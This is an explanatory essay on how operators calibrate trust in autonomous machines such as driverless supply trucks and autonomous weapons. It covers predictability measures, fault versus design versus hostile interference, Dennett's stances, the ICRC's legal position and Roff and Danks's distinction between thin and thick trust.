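# Trusting Machines That Behave Unpredictably: How Operators Judge Competence and Intent

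## What trust, predictability and intention mean for a machine

Trust in automation is a field of research on how people come to rely on machines that act without step-by-step control, and how well founded that reliance is. Its older cases come from cockpits, paper mills and ships' bridges. It now also covers drones, weapons, driverless vehicles and AI agents, which are programs that carry out long tasks on a computer with little supervision. A machine's operator is the person who directs or supervises it and can accept, question or override what it does. Part of the field concerns how operators should respond when a machine does something unexpected.

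Suppose an unmanned truck is carrying medical supplies to a field hospital on a route its operator approved that morning. Forty minutes into the trip, it turns off the road onto a farm track. Nothing on the operator's screen explains the turn, and the satellite fix, engine and radio link all read normal. The truck's planning software may be avoiding a closed bridge, or a worn sensor may have put the truck on the wrong road. Somebody may also be transmitting false satellite signals, in which case the readings look normal because the truck can't detect the deception. The operator has about a minute to decide whether to let the truck continue, stop it or take over the steering.

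*Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a research review, describes how the automated navigation system on the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground.

Armies accept the risk of such moments because automation can keep soldiers out of danger. *Trusted Partners* (Konaev, Huang and Chahal, 2021) cites an estimate by RAND, an American policy institute, that a convoy with soldiers only in the lead truck would put 37 percent fewer of them at risk than current practice does. When the machine is a weapon, the operator's choice is also a matter of policy. The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons, *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designers to leave commanders and operators able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

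### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is an operator's willingness to be vulnerable to a machine's actions, based on the expectation that they will serve the task. This adapts Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's 1995 definition of trust in general, which Lee and See describe as the most widely used. Lee and See themselves place trust one step earlier, as an attitude rather than an intention. They draw on a model from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour if circumstances allow. For an operator, whether trust is an attitude or an intention matters less than the fact that neither is behaviour.

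Reliance is the behaviour of letting the machine act. An operator can trust an autopilot and still steer by hand because there is no time to engage it. Reliance without trust is at least as common. Devitt (2018), in *Trustworthiness of Autonomous Systems*, points to people who accept an app's privacy policy knowing that the company may sell their data, because the service is too useful to give up. Razin and Alexander (2024), in *Developing AI Trust*, a paper for defence testers, describe how a system that explains too much can overload its operators until they rely on it because they cannot handle more work. Leaving the truck running therefore shows very little about an operator's trust, and an experiment that only counts overrides may be measuring workload.

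Trustworthiness consists of the properties of a machine, and of the people who build and secure it, that would justify trust. A machine's trustworthiness depends on its job. Devitt imagines engineers taking the software from a pepper-picking robot, which can drop one vegetable in ten without much harm, and reconfiguring it for a robot that lifts children out of a boat.

Trust is calibrated when it matches how well the machine performs in the situation at hand. Kraus et al. (2019), in *The more you know*, a study of automated driving, describe the ideal as trust that corresponds exactly to a system's objective capabilities and actual performance. Lee and See graph the same idea with capability on one axis and trust on the other. Calibrated trust lies on the diagonal, with overtrust above it and distrust below. They also describe two kinds of specificity that matter when a machine behaves unexpectedly.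 Trust has high functional specificity if the operator can doubt the truck's navigation while still trusting its brakes. It has high temporal specificity if it follows the truck's capability from moment to moment, so that even after two hundred good deliveries the operator's trust still responds to how the truck is handling the farm track now.

Lee and See, however, label the horizontal axis of their graph "automation capability" and put "trustworthiness" beneath it in brackets, as if the two were one quantity. A hijacked truck may be as capable as it was an hour earlier, but its operator can no longer trust it because somebody else controls it.

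### What trust can rest on

Lee and See fill much of that gap by naming three grounds for trust in automation. Performance is what the automation does, including its past and present reliability and its ability to achieve the operator's goals. Process is how it works, and in particular whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why it was built, and trust on this ground depends on whether people are using it for what its designers intended. The truck's operator might have all three grounds. She has watched it deliver on time for months, and she knows that its software replans around blocked roads and that its makers built it for supply runs in dry country.

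Operators also infer one ground for trust from another. They take a long run of good performance as a sign of a sound process, and they use a known purpose to infer what the process probably is. Problems arise when an observation contradicts such an inference, as when the truck turns off. Lee and See expect trust to hold up better when it has several grounds rather than one, and they cite evidence that trust based on a partner's motives is less fragile than trust based on reliability alone. That evidence comes from close relationships between people, so it applies to trucks only by analogy. The idea has still been influential, and the philosophers Heather Roff and David Danks base their account of trust in weapons on knowing why a machine acts.

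Devitt borrows a simpler model from management research, in which trust has two components. Competence covers a machine's skills, reliability and experience, and integrity covers its motives, honesty and character. Devitt writes trust as a function of the two, T = f(C, I), but does not specify the function. An operator therefore cannot use the formula to work out how much competence would make up for doubtful integrity, or whether any amount could.

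One reviewer objected that reliability is a sign of competence, not a part of it. Devitt replied with the example of an experienced carpenter whose life has fallen apart. He still has the skill but no longer turns up sober. Similarly, a loose connector may make a truck unreliable even if its software is excellent.

Integrity is the harder half of trust to apply to a machine, because it is hard to say what honesty would mean for a truck. Devitt suggests that the demand for integrity should perhaps apply to engineers, designers and company representatives. If they report truthfully to regulators and other experts on how the machine works, the machine may not need to convey integrity. In that case, a judgment about the machine's integrity is a judgment about these people, most of whom the operator has never met.

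The two schemes partly overlap. Competence is close to Lee and See's performance. Integrity covers most of purpose and some of process, while Lee and See's table lists "integrity" under process and "benevolence" under purpose. Razin and Alexander also separate integrity, the expectation that a system will follow norms and laws, from benevolence, the expectation that it will support the goal its user has entrusted to it. A truck could fail on integrity alone by driving through a protected site to reach the hospital, or on benevolence alone by obeying every traffic rule but going to the wrong town.

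### Predictability of action and predictability of outcome

Lee and See list predictability under performance, but the word covers two things. Predictability of action is how well an operator can predict what the machine will do next. Predictability of outcome is how well an operator can predict whether it will complete the task within acceptable limits. Two hypothetical vehicles show how these differ.

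Vehicle A picks at random among 50 equally likely routes and arrives on time on 99 percent of its trips. Vehicle B always takes the same route and arrives on time on 90 percent. An operator who guesses A's route will be right about one time in fifty. Information theory measures uncertainty about the route in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty in the toss of a fair coin. A choice among *n* equally likely options has log₂ *n* bits of uncertainty, so A's route has log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, and B's has zero.

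The same measure applies to the outcome. If a vehicle arrives on time with probability *p*, the uncertainty about whether it will be on time is −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂ (1 − *p*), which is about 0.08 bits for A and 0.47 bits for B. Although nobody can predict A's movements, its punctuality is roughly a sixth as uncertain as B's. Over a thousand trips, A will be late about ten times and B about a hundred times.

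Most people who need the supplies would choose A, but predictability of outcome is worth having only alongside competence, since a vehicle that was late every time would score zero on outcome uncertainty. The result also depends on what counts as acceptable. If one of the fifty routes runs through a village that convoys must avoid, A breaks that rule on one trip in fifty, and its share of acceptable trips is at most 98 percent, however punctual it is. Engineers could deal with this by setting operating limits, which are boundaries of place, time, target and action that they prevent the machine from crossing. A would then no longer use the village route.

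B's regularity lets its operator know at once that something has changed when B makes a wrong turn, a benefit that its arrival record doesn't show. If an intruder steered A onto one of its fifty usual routes, its operator would see nothing unusual. However, A's makers may have randomised its routes so that nobody could lie in wait for it.

### Fault, design or hostile interference

An unexpected action can have three kinds of explanation, and each calls for its own response.

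A fault is an unexpected action caused by an accidental defect in hardware, software, data or set-up. If a worn sensor has sent the truck down the farm track, the operator should stop the truck or drive it remotely, send the supplies another way, and have the sensor replaced. She can still trust the parts of her display that do not depend on that sensor.

Design explains an action that follows from how the makers built or trained the machine, whether or not they foresaw it. Nothing is broken, so the operator has to work out whether the action serves the task. If the bridge is closed, she should let the truck take the detour and revise her expectations. If the detour is a bad idea, she should override it and then press the makers to change the software or tighten the operating limits, because every truck with the same software is liable to do the same thing at that bridge.

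Hostile interference means that an adversary has caused the action, for example by hacking the machine or feeding it false signals. The operator can no longer trust the green lights, so she needs to check the truck's position independently of the truck, such as with a drone overhead or a soldier with binoculars. She should cut off whatever connection the intruder may be using, keep the logs and warn the operators of other vehicles. Halting the truck, the cautious choice if a sensor has failed, could be a mistake here because the adversary may want it to stop on the farm track.

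An operator who misjudges why a machine is behaving unexpectedly may respond in a way that does harm. An operator who treats an attack as a fault may restart a truck and send it out again with the intruder still in the system. If the operator mistakes a sensible detour for an attack, they may cut the link to a healthy vehicle and lose the delivery.

The original 2012 version of the military directive on autonomous weapons, as DefenceTalk quoted it, recognised this range of causes. It listed human error, malfunctions, coding errors, cyber attacks, jamming, spoofing (the false signals of the truck example), decoys and "unanticipated situations on the battlefield". In the truck's case, the human error might be a waypoint that someone typed in wrongly, which is a fault of set-up. The directive groups all of these as failures, but unanticipated situations fit oddly there, because the machine may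 be doing exactly what its makers built it to do in a place they never pictured.

A machine's makers introduce its bugs as well as its intended features, so it can be unclear whether a behavior is a fault or part of the design. A workable test is to compare the code with its specification. The behavior is a fault if the code departs from the specification, and part of the design if the code follows it, even when the consequences surprise everyone. This distinction is harder to draw for systems that learn from data, because nobody wrote down most of what they do.

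The explanations can also combine. Konaev and colleagues note that adversaries can trick machine-learning systems into malfunctioning, and give the example of an algorithm that mistook an image of a turtle for a gun after someone altered the image's pixels in ways no human eye could see. The attacker exploited a weakness that came from the algorithm's training, not from a breakdown, so a proper response has to deal with both the attacker and the weakness. An accident can also make an attack easier, for example if a damaged antenna leaves the truck dependent on a signal that is easier to fake.

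The operator seldom knows in the first minute which explanation is true. She may be in what psychologists call suspicion, a state in which a person is uncertain, thinks someone may intend harm, and actively searches for an explanation.

### Whose intentions

People who want to explain a machine's behaviour soon ask what it was "trying" to do. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave the standard account of when such talk is useful. *Intentional Systems* (Dennett, 1971) uses the example of a player who wants to predict a chess computer's next move. The player could work from the computer's circuits and the laws of physics, which Dennett called the physical stance, but this would be hopelessly laborious. The player could take the design stance and predict that the computer will do what its program and parts are designed to do. Or the player could take the intentional stance and treat the computer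 as a rational opponent that knows where the pieces are and wants to win.

People use the design stance every day. *True Believers* (Dennett, 1981) gives the example of an alarm clock, since almost anyone can say when it will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. In the same essay, an observer taking the intentional stance treats the thing as a rational agent. The observer works out what it ought to believe, given its position and purpose, and what it ought to want, then predicts that it will act on those beliefs to get what it wants. This gives a quick and plausible explanation of the truck's behavior, which is that it takes the track because it "wants" to reach the hospital and "believes" that the bridge is closed.

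In 1971 Dennett held that describing a computer as having beliefs does not imply that it really has them. By 1981 he was arguing that anything whose behavior the intentional strategy reliably predicts is a believer in the fullest sense. An operator does not need to settle whether a machine has beliefs, but she does need to know how her predictions can fail. Predictions from the design stance fail if something breaks. Predictions from the intentional stance fail then too, and also if the machine is poorly designed, because they assume it will do the sensible thing.

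Dennett observed that when people predict an agent's behavior from its beliefs and desires and the prediction fails, they first revise what they suppose the agent knows or wants, and only later question its rationality. This habit is reasonable with colleagues, but with the truck it encourages the operator to think that the software must have detected something she missed, and to keep thinking so while a broken sensor leads the truck further from the road.

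Dennett thought people could switch freely between stances toward a computer, taking the intentional stance as its opponent, the design stance as its redesigner and the physical stance as its repairman. The physical stance suits a fault, and the design stance suits a design problem. Hostile interference fits this scheme less well, because the operator needs to work out the beliefs and goals of the person interfering with the truck, rather than those of the truck itself.

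*The Design Stance and Its Artefacts* (Vermaas, Carrara and colleagues, 2010) shows that Dennett used the design stance in two ways. Sometimes it involves only functions, so an old iron can serve as a doorstop whatever its maker had in mind. At other times it involves working out what the designers wanted and why, which means taking the intentional stance towards them by treating them as having beliefs and goals. An operator who knows that the truck has a rerouting function can predict that it will reroute. Knowing why the makers included that function also helps her judge whether they would have wanted it to operate on a farm track after heavy rain.

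"The machine's intentions" can therefore mean its makers' purpose, which for the truck is safe and punctual delivery. It can also mean the machine's own goals, in the limited sense of what its software actually optimises for. These may differ from the makers' purpose if, for instance, the planner minimises travel time and gives no weight to mud. Or it can mean the aims of whoever controls the machine at the moment, who may be the operator, her commander or an intruder.

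A person with a transmitter can use false satellite signals to send a truck to a place of their choosing. The makers' purpose is unchanged, and the software is still steering for the hospital as it was set to do, but it is working from a false position.

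## The case that an unpredictable machine should not be trusted

On one view, the operator should never have relied on her truck if it could surprise her by turning onto a farm track. *Why humans can’t trust AI* (The Conversation, 2023) states, "Trust is grounded in predictability." People trust friends who surprise them, so the claim is easy to dispute in this form. A stronger version starts from what relying on a machine requires when lives are at stake.

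1. An operator who relies on a machine in high-stakes work has to plan around it. She commits people, supplies and time on the assumption that it will behave in certain ways.
2. She can plan around it only if she can forecast its behaviour accurately enough for what is at stake.
3. An unpredictable machine is one whose behaviour she cannot forecast that accurately.
4. She therefore cannot plan around an unpredictable machine.
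5. She can answer for a result only if she could have foreseen it and acted on what she foresaw.
6. She therefore cannot answer for what an unpredictable machine does.
7. Nobody should trust a machine with high-stakes work if its operator can neither plan around it nor answer for the results.

It follows that nobody should trust an unpredictable machine with high-stakes work. The argument does not depend on the machine performing badly, so a good delivery record would not be enough to rebut it.

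### Surprises that turn out well

Taddeo, Ziosi and colleagues (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence for National Security*, call the underlying worry the predictability problem. They define a system's predictability as the degree to which someone can answer the question "what will an AI system do?" In their account, the problem includes both correct and incorrect outcomes. They ask whether people could have foreseen an outcome when they put the system into use, not whether it follows logically from how the system works.

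An unpredictable machine can be dangerous even when its choice is correct, because other people plan around what they expect it to do. Suppose the truck is right to leave the road, because the bridge ahead is closed and the farm track is firm. If a nearby gun battery has planned its fire on the understanding that no friendly vehicle will be on that track, the gunners may shell the truck.

Taddeo and colleagues trace the unpredictability of AI systems to two sources. First, so much goes into designing, developing and deploying a system that nobody can account for every error or every behaviour that might emerge. Second, even a system made without errors could produce outcomes that were formally correct but unwanted, and that nobody could have foreseen at deployment. The errors are faults, but the formally correct outcomes come from the design, so a maker who removed every fault from the truck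 would still leave its operator open to surprises.

*Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), a study of large language models in military decision-making, applies the same idea to models that work as designed. Its examples are models that invent facts, repeat misinformation or detect patterns where none exist. It links these failures to noisy or overly broad training data, long exchanges and unfamiliar operating conditions. It also cites Taddeo and colleagues on how thorough evaluation can reduce the problem.

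Taddeo and colleagues accept much of the numbered argument but not its conclusion. They propose adapting a safety engineering rule that requires operators to keep risk "as low as reasonably practical", and they would accept less risk as the impact of a decision rises. An agency could therefore use a somewhat unpredictable system to sort documents but not to help choose targets.

### Measuring predictability

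If some unpredictability is tolerable, it helps to measure it. In *Predictable artificial intelligence*, published in the journal *Artificial Intelligence* in 2026, Zhou, Casares and colleagues propose a formal measure. They want to forecast validity, meaning how good the result is by some chosen standard. For a self-driving car, that could mean forecasting whether it reaches its destination safely, without forecasting every turn of the wheel.

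A forecaster, who may be a person or a program, states the probability that the machine will succeed at a particular task. A scoring rule then penalises the forecast according to what happened. One such rule, the Brier score, takes the squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting success as 1 and failure as 0. Unpredictability, *Q*, is the lowest average penalty that any forecaster in a given family can achieve:

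*Q* = min E[*S*(*p̂*(*V* | *i*, *s*, *u*), *v*)]

Here *p̂* is the forecast of validity *V* for task *i*, system *s* and user *u*. The actual result is *v*, *S* is the penalty, and E is the average over tasks. The minimum is over all forecasters in the family, which may have limited data or computing power.

In the earlier hypothetical, vehicle A takes random routes and is on time on 99 percent of its trips, while vehicle B keeps to one road and is on time on 90 percent. If the forecaster knows only these on-time rates, A's unpredictability is 0.99 × 0.01² + 0.01 × 0.99², or about 0.01, and B's is 0.09.

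Now suppose B makes one trip a day and is late only on market days, one day in ten, when carts block its road. A forecaster with a calendar would predict every trip correctly, and B's unpredictability would drop to zero without any change to the vehicle. Defined this way, unpredictability depends on the forecaster as well as the machine, so an operator can sometimes reduce it by learning more.

An operator who has the calendar might well prefer B to A. She could send B out on the nine days in ten when it is certain to be on time and use another vehicle on the tenth, whereas A's rarer delays would come without warning. Zhou and colleagues make the same case with six imaginary self-driving cars, each with an average validity of 62.5 percent. One car's failures depend on how winding the road is and another's on fog, so a passenger can tell from the map or the weather when to leave the car at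 home. Two of the cars fail in ways that no simple combination of bends and fog explains, so their passengers cannot tell when to avoid using them. The paper's preprint, *Predictable Artificial Intelligence* (2023), uses the term "validity envelope" for the largest set of conditions in which a machine does well enough and the forecasts of its success are accurate enough, which for B means every day without a market.

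Zhou and colleagues conclude that developers should put predictability ahead of performance. They argue that trust, legal liability, control and safety all depend on it. Liability, for example, applies when a different decision could have avoided a foreseeable risk. A person at the wheel of a self-driving car is a poor safeguard if she can't tell far enough in advance which conditions will make the car fail.

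Their examples support a weaker claim. All six cars have the same average performance, so predictability only breaks a tie, and in the body of the paper they claim only that more predictable systems are preferable "all else being equal". They also point out that a system that always failed would be perfectly predictable. In another example, an AI system sends customers' complaints to one of five departments. They put the predictability of a system that picks departments at random at 20 percent, but this seems to be a slip. They define predictability here as the chance that the best forecaster correctly anticipates whether the system will be right. A forecaster who always answered "wrong" would be correct four times in five, so the figure should be 80 percent. A nearly useless machine can be easy to predict, so an operator has to weigh how often a machine succeeds against how well she can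 tell when it will.

### One flaw in a whole fleet

Averages over single trips also leave out what happens when many copies of a machine are running. In *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, the defence analyst Paul Scharre (2016) divides control over an autonomous system into two abilities. The operator must be able to predict accurately how the system will behave where she is using it, including when it will fail, and to correct it if it departs from her intentions. If she cannot correct it in time, her control depends on prediction alone.

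Scharre compares two weapons that destroy radars. The HARM, a homing missile, flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that its operator has chosen. The Harpy can circle over a wide area for more than two and a half hours, searching for radars. If the same defect made both mistake civilian objects for enemy radars, the Harpy would have much more time to find a wrong target, and its operator might not be able to call it back.

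He adds that soldiers make mistakes that kill friends and civilians, but thousands of soldiers are very unlikely to make exactly the same mistake. Identical armed machines can, because a flaw in one machine's software is likely to be in all of them.

If each of 1,000 soldiers has a one-in-a-thousand chance of attacking a wrong target on a given day, independently of the others, the force will average one wrong attack a day. A force of 1,000 weapons would have the same average if they shared a flaw that had a one-in-a-thousand chance each day of making every one of them attack a wrong target. The soldiers would make ten or more wrong attacks in a day roughly once in ten million days. The weapons would go almost three years, on average, between days with any wrong attacks, and would then make 1,000 at once. A commander who watched the weapons for a year would have about a 69 percent chance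 of seeing no wrong attacks.

Scharre gives a real example of a shared flaw, though no weapon fired. Eight F-22 fighters were crossing the international date line on their first deployment to the Pacific when all their onboard computer systems shut down, and the air force nearly lost the aircraft. The date line's location was well known, but testing had not revealed how the software would react to it. Scharre also cites rates of 0.1 to 0.5 errors per thousand lines of code for some rigorously tested software. At those rates, the F-35 fighter's more than 20 million lines would contain at least 2,000 errors.

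He rejects the idea that complex autonomous systems are simply unpredictable. Operators may be able to predict such a system well under most conditions, but nobody can check its behaviour under all conditions, so they do not know where it will start to fail. Two military papers make similar points about AI. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) contrasts mechanical systems, which typically fail in repeatable ways, with AI systems, whose failures depend on context and are hard to anticipate. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) adds that small changes in input can produce chaotic changes in output. It also claims that machine learning, unlike ordinary deterministic software, cannot be tested exhaustively, but the F-22 case suggests that ordinary software has the same problem.

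The fleet argument is an objection to identical machines rather than unpredictable ones. Scharre argues that soldiers are resilient because different people may reach different conclusions in the same situation. This variation makes each soldier harder to predict, but it also makes a thousand of them less likely to fail together. An army could get some of the same protection by running different software on different vehicles, but its operators would then have more kinds of behaviour to learn.

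### Why teams need predictability

Researchers who study human-machine teams have a separate reason to require predictability, because operators and machines often have to work at the same time. Taddeo and colleagues want governance to centre on the team of people and AI, and they recommend standards and certification for the AI's predictability. *AI, Trust, and Teaming* (2026) similarly treats people as working with a machine towards shared goals instead of merely using it.

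Partners who act at the same time have to predict each other's actions because they can't wait to see them. Soldiers clearing mines ahead of the truck have to know which road it will take before it gets there. If they don't, one of them must stop clearing to watch it. The truck's software also has to predict where the soldiers will walk. A truck that always reached the hospital would still be a bad partner if the soldiers couldn't tell where to clear.

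*AI, Trust, and Teaming* takes teams of people and animals as its starting model, and these teams give some idea of how much predictability is enough. A search dog's handler can't predict which way the dog will turn next in a collapsed building, but she can plan a search because she knows how it will behave when it finds someone and when she calls it back.

### The argument in the law of war

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) makes a closely related argument about weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention. Its position paper *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026), which first appeared in October 2025, starts from the legal duty of those who plan, decide on or carry out an attack to determine whether it is lawful. The user of an autonomous weapon does not choose the specific target or know precisely when and where the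 weapon will strike, so she must assess in advance every strike it could make over the whole area and period in which it is active.

The ICRC concludes that such an assessment is possible only if strict constraints limit the number of potential outcomes. It wants a treaty to prohibit autonomous weapons "whose functioning and effects cannot be sufficiently understood, predicted or explained". It is particularly concerned about weapons whose machine learning changes how they function after activation, because the weapon may no longer behave as it did when the user assessed it.

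Governments have been meeting in Geneva to discuss the text of a possible treaty on autonomous weapons. Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors disarmament talks, reported that before the experts' session in March 2026 some participants objected that the text had lost earlier language on predictability. One delegation wanted to prohibit unpredictable systems altogether. By August the draft contained both a predictability requirement and a ban on using autonomous weapons if their effects cannot be anticipated and limited as the law requires. In its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC urged states to keep both. That month Gisel, speaking for the ICRC, told Al-Monitor (2026) that unpredictable weapons are those whose operators cannot adequately anticipate the effects of using force. He stressed that the ICRC was not asking for a ban on all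 autonomous weapons.

The ICRC requires that users know everything a weapon might do and that every possibility be lawful. Users can meet this requirement without knowing which possibility will occur. For example, a ship's crew who switch on an automatic gun against incoming missiles can't predict which missile it will hit or exactly when. But if only missiles can come within the gun's range, the crew can still judge every possible strike beforehand.

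### Actions, outcomes and rare failures

In the numbered argument, "behaviour" means both actions and outcomes. The planning steps require forecasts of outcomes and of some actions. The surgeons at the field hospital need to know only that the supplies will arrive, but the gunners and the soldiers clearing mines need to know where the truck will be. As more people make plans that depend on the truck's route, somebody has to be able to predict more of its actions.

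An operator can answer for a result without having predicted exactly what the machine would do. She can answer for sending A out if she knew all fifty routes, had judged each of them acceptable and knew how often the vehicle was late, even if she did not know which route it would take that morning. If she left the route through the forbidden village on the list, she should answer for A taking it, because she could have foreseen that it might.

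The case for predictability of action is stronger for a weapon than for a supply truck, because a weapon does harm as soon as it strikes, and hitting the right target later does not make up for hitting a wrong one first. The ICRC's version of this case still allows some uncertainty about which lawful target the weapon will strike.

Anyone who argues that the truck is untrustworthy because it took an unforeseen turn must also show that the turn makes the outcome harder to foresee or upsets a plan that depended on the route.

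Defenders of the argument can reasonably reply that outcomes are hard to forecast without some understanding of actions. An operator who doesn't know how the truck chooses its routes can judge it only by its record, which provides little evidence about rare failures. To be 95 percent confident that a truck fails on fewer than one trip in 1,000, she would need to see about 3,000 trips in a row without a failure. For one in a million, she would need about three million. Both figures assume that the trips are independent and take place under similar conditions, an assumption that a shared flaw like the one in the F-22s would violate. If she knows how the software plans routes, she may be able to rule out some failures without waiting to see whether they happen.

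### When surprise is the purpose

Supporters of autonomy reply that surprise is often what people want from it. Scharre makes this point himself. A self-driving car is difficult to build for crowded streets because nobody can list in advance exactly when it must stop, go or turn, so engineers have to leave those decisions to the car. An operator who could forecast every action would have little need for a machine that makes decisions. Sometimes the surprising choice is also better than anything the operator would have thought of, as when the Go program AlphaGo, on move 37 of a 2016 game, made a play that experts at first took for a mistake.

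In war, an adversary can also exploit a system's predictable behaviour to trick it, which Scharre calls behavioural hacking. For example, if a truck always brakes for obstacles of a certain size, an adversary can stop it by putting a box of that size in its path.

Zhou and colleagues answer the point about surprise by arguing that a machine's actions can be unpredictable as long as people can predict whether it will succeed. They accept that nobody can predict every action of a self-driving car, but think this is fine if passengers can tell beforehand whether it will get them there safely. Similarly, a company that asks a language model for a marketing speech may want surprising wording but still want to know in advance that the speech will follow the outline, contain nothing offensive and persuade its audience. *Unpredictability of AI* (2019) draws a comparison with physics, in which people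 can usually predict the outcome of common processes without knowing what particular atoms do.

A machine can be unpredictable to an enemy while remaining predictable to its operator. If vehicle A chose its route at random and sent it to the operator over an encrypted link before leaving, she would know the route, but an ambusher would still face 5.6 bits of uncertainty. She would have to protect that link, since an intruder who could read it would know the route too.

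Defenders who give these answers keep the argument but narrow it. They no longer hold that a surprising action is itself a reason to distrust a machine. Instead, they base trust on whether the operator can foresee when the machine will succeed and when it will fail. Some uncertainty about this will remain. *Unpredictability of AI* concludes that AI can never be completely safe, though people can make it safer because they can predict some of what it will do.

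Someone can also deliberately make a forecast of success wrong. A program that predicts the truck's arrival from the weather, the traffic and its past trips does not account for false satellite signals. If an attacker used such signals to lead the truck somewhere else, the program could still give a 99 percent chance of success, and the unexpected turn might be the operator's only warning.

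## The case that trust can rest on knowing why a machine acts

People often trust someone whose next action they can't predict. Danks (2017), in *Finding trust and understanding in autonomous technologies*, compares his trust in his computer with his trust in his wife. He trusts the computer because he knows how it will function, including when it will break down, and he would stop trusting it if it began to behave differently. His wife sometimes surprises him, but he trusts her because he understands her beliefs, values and personality, and so knows why she does things.

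In *Trust but Verify*, Roff and Danks (2018) apply this contrast to autonomous weapons. They accept that such weapons will be hard to predict. They argue that soldiers could still come to trust them, but not under armies' current procedures for buying, training with and deploying them.

### Equipment and comrades

In the slides of a talk, *How to (Not) Trust an Autonomous Weapons System*, Roff and Danks describe a weapon that picks out and attacks targets without an operator's intervention, responds to changes in its surroundings, and makes plans that reach beyond its immediate goal. They distinguish planning from learning, so a weapon whose software never changes after delivery could still fit this description. They were describing weapons they expected in the near future, not those already in service.

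The argument starts from two kinds of trust. Thin trust means knowing what something will do. It depends on predictable, reliable behaviour and works only in familiar conditions. Thick trust means knowing why something acts as it does, and it can carry over to new conditions if the reasons make sense there.

Soldiers need only thin trust in their equipment. A soldier relies on a rifle because it fires when she pulls the trigger, and the reason it fires is purely mechanical. But soldiers need thick trust in one another, because battlefield conditions change quickly and no training can cover all of them. Two soldiers who have never fought in a flooded village can still rely on each other there if each knows what the other is trying to protect.

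Soldiers can't predict a truly autonomous weapon well enough for thin trust, because it can act in new ways even in familiar conditions, and war keeps producing unfamiliar ones. They would have to understand its values, beliefs and dispositions instead. But they are unlikely to learn these under present procedures, and human ideas about reasons and desires may not apply to the weapon, particularly if it learns. Roff and Danks conclude that soldiers currently have no way to come to trust such a weapon. The result, at least for the near future, is the paradox that soldiers can trust a weapon less as it becomes more autonomous.

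Whether thin trust fails depends on what soldiers need to predict. An operator could have trusted vehicle A, with its 50 random routes, on its delivery record alone. But if the supply truck has made two hundred deliveries in dry country, its operator can infer very little from them about how it will behave in a flood. If she also knows that its planner minimises travel time and gives no weight to mud, she can work out that the truck may well head for a waterlogged track and get stuck.

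In that example, knowing why a machine acts is another way of predicting it. Danks comes close to this view in Increment's interview *Can an autonomous weapons system be trusted?*, where he explains that people value transparency and explanation in an AI system because they need that information to trust it in a surprising situation. An officer who orders a robot to clear a room of hostile forces doesn't know how it will move through the room, and may not know whom it will classify as hostile. To judge whether it will do the right kind of thing, she has to know what it prioritises and what actions are available to it. She is still predicting what the robot will do, but in less detail. Danks adds that nobody in a military chain of command would want a truly unpredictable weapon, because whoever deployed it would be responsible for its failures.

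Knowing a machine's reasons can also lower trust. An operator who learns that the planner doesn't account for mud has grounds to keep the truck at home after rain. Good reasons also don't make up for a lack of skill. A soldier may understand and admire a comrade's motives and still not want him to fire the mortar.

An occasional paper from RUSI, a British defence institute, disagrees with Roff and Danks about what trust in AI requires. It argues that people can trust an AI by having certain expectations of its behaviour, without attributing intentions or morality to it. The paper agrees that performance and reliability are not enough, but the other requirements it identifies concern people. Commanders have to trust the purpose for which someone is using the AI, and armies have to change their organisation, culture and leadership. The disagreement is smaller than it seems if a weapon's "values"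 are simply the priorities its designers gave it.

### Handlers, shared training and procurement

Roff and Danks survey three possible changes to current practice in their article and list three routes to trust in their talk. One option is a specialist handler, a soldier who works with a single machine as a dog handler works with one dog. The rest of the unit would not need to understand the weapon, because they could rely on the handler's judgment. This concentrates the knowledge in one person, so a unit that lost its handler would have nobody present who understood the weapon.

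Another is to train the whole unit together with the weapon, either in boot camp or on low-stakes missions. West Point has begun something similar with Spot, a milder machine. According to the Modern War Institute, cadets train in the field with the four-legged robot, which avoids obstacles by itself and does reconnaissance in combat exercises.

The talk also proposes a new way to develop and acquire weapons, so that everyone involved understands the machines and their uses. Roff and Danks suggest that armies might need all three. The procurement change has the widest reach, since a handler or a unit can only teach and practise what somebody has found out about the weapon. If a contract doesn't require the maker to disclose how the software ranks its goals, the unit may have to guess.

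American policy has moved some way in this direction. Mezzacappa and colleagues (2025) note that the Defense Department's strategy for responsible AI makes "warfighter trust" one of its tenets and calls for education, training and a framework for testing and evaluation with real-time monitoring. Testing mostly supports thin trust, because it measures what a machine does. *Trust but verify* (Lushenko, 2024) similarly reports that American service members' trust in AI partners depends on the machines' technical specifications, their perceived effectiveness and regulatory oversight. Specifications might include a machine's priorities, but a machine can be highly effective and closely overseen without a soldier knowing why it acts.

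### The ball in the road

Danks himself raised the most serious difficulty for thick trust a year before the article on weapons appeared. He argues that people can work out one another's reasons fairly easily because they all think in roughly the same way, even though their beliefs, desires and experiences differ. They watch what someone does, assume that the person reasons as they would, and infer what the person wants. This inference goes wrong with a self-driving car because the car doesn't reason as they do.

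His example is a ball that rolls into the road. Most human drivers slow down sharply, because a child may be running after it. Passengers in a self-driving car expect it to recognise the ball and prepare to stop for a child. But the car's software may treat the ball only as an obstacle, and the car may swerve round it without slowing. If so, the car has not malfunctioned. The passengers have taken Dennett's intentional stance towards a machine whose behaviour they could have predicted only from its design.

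The passengers may have watched the car for months before this happens. Every time it braked for a pedestrian or steered round a parked van, they could have explained its behaviour equally well by saying that it looks out for people or that it avoids collisions. The two explanations predict different actions only when something harmless appears that a person would read as a warning. More months of ordinary driving would have made the passengers more confident, but would not have shown them which explanation was right. Danks concludes that nobody can develop interpersonal trust in a self-driving car simply by watching it drive.

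This defeats one version of the position, in which soldiers and machines get to know each other by spending time together, and it counts against handlers and shared training if they provide only exposure. Like someone working with a machine, a dog handler has to avoid reading human motives into her dog. But she can draw on long experience of other dogs, and her next dog will resemble this one much more than a new software release may resemble the old one.

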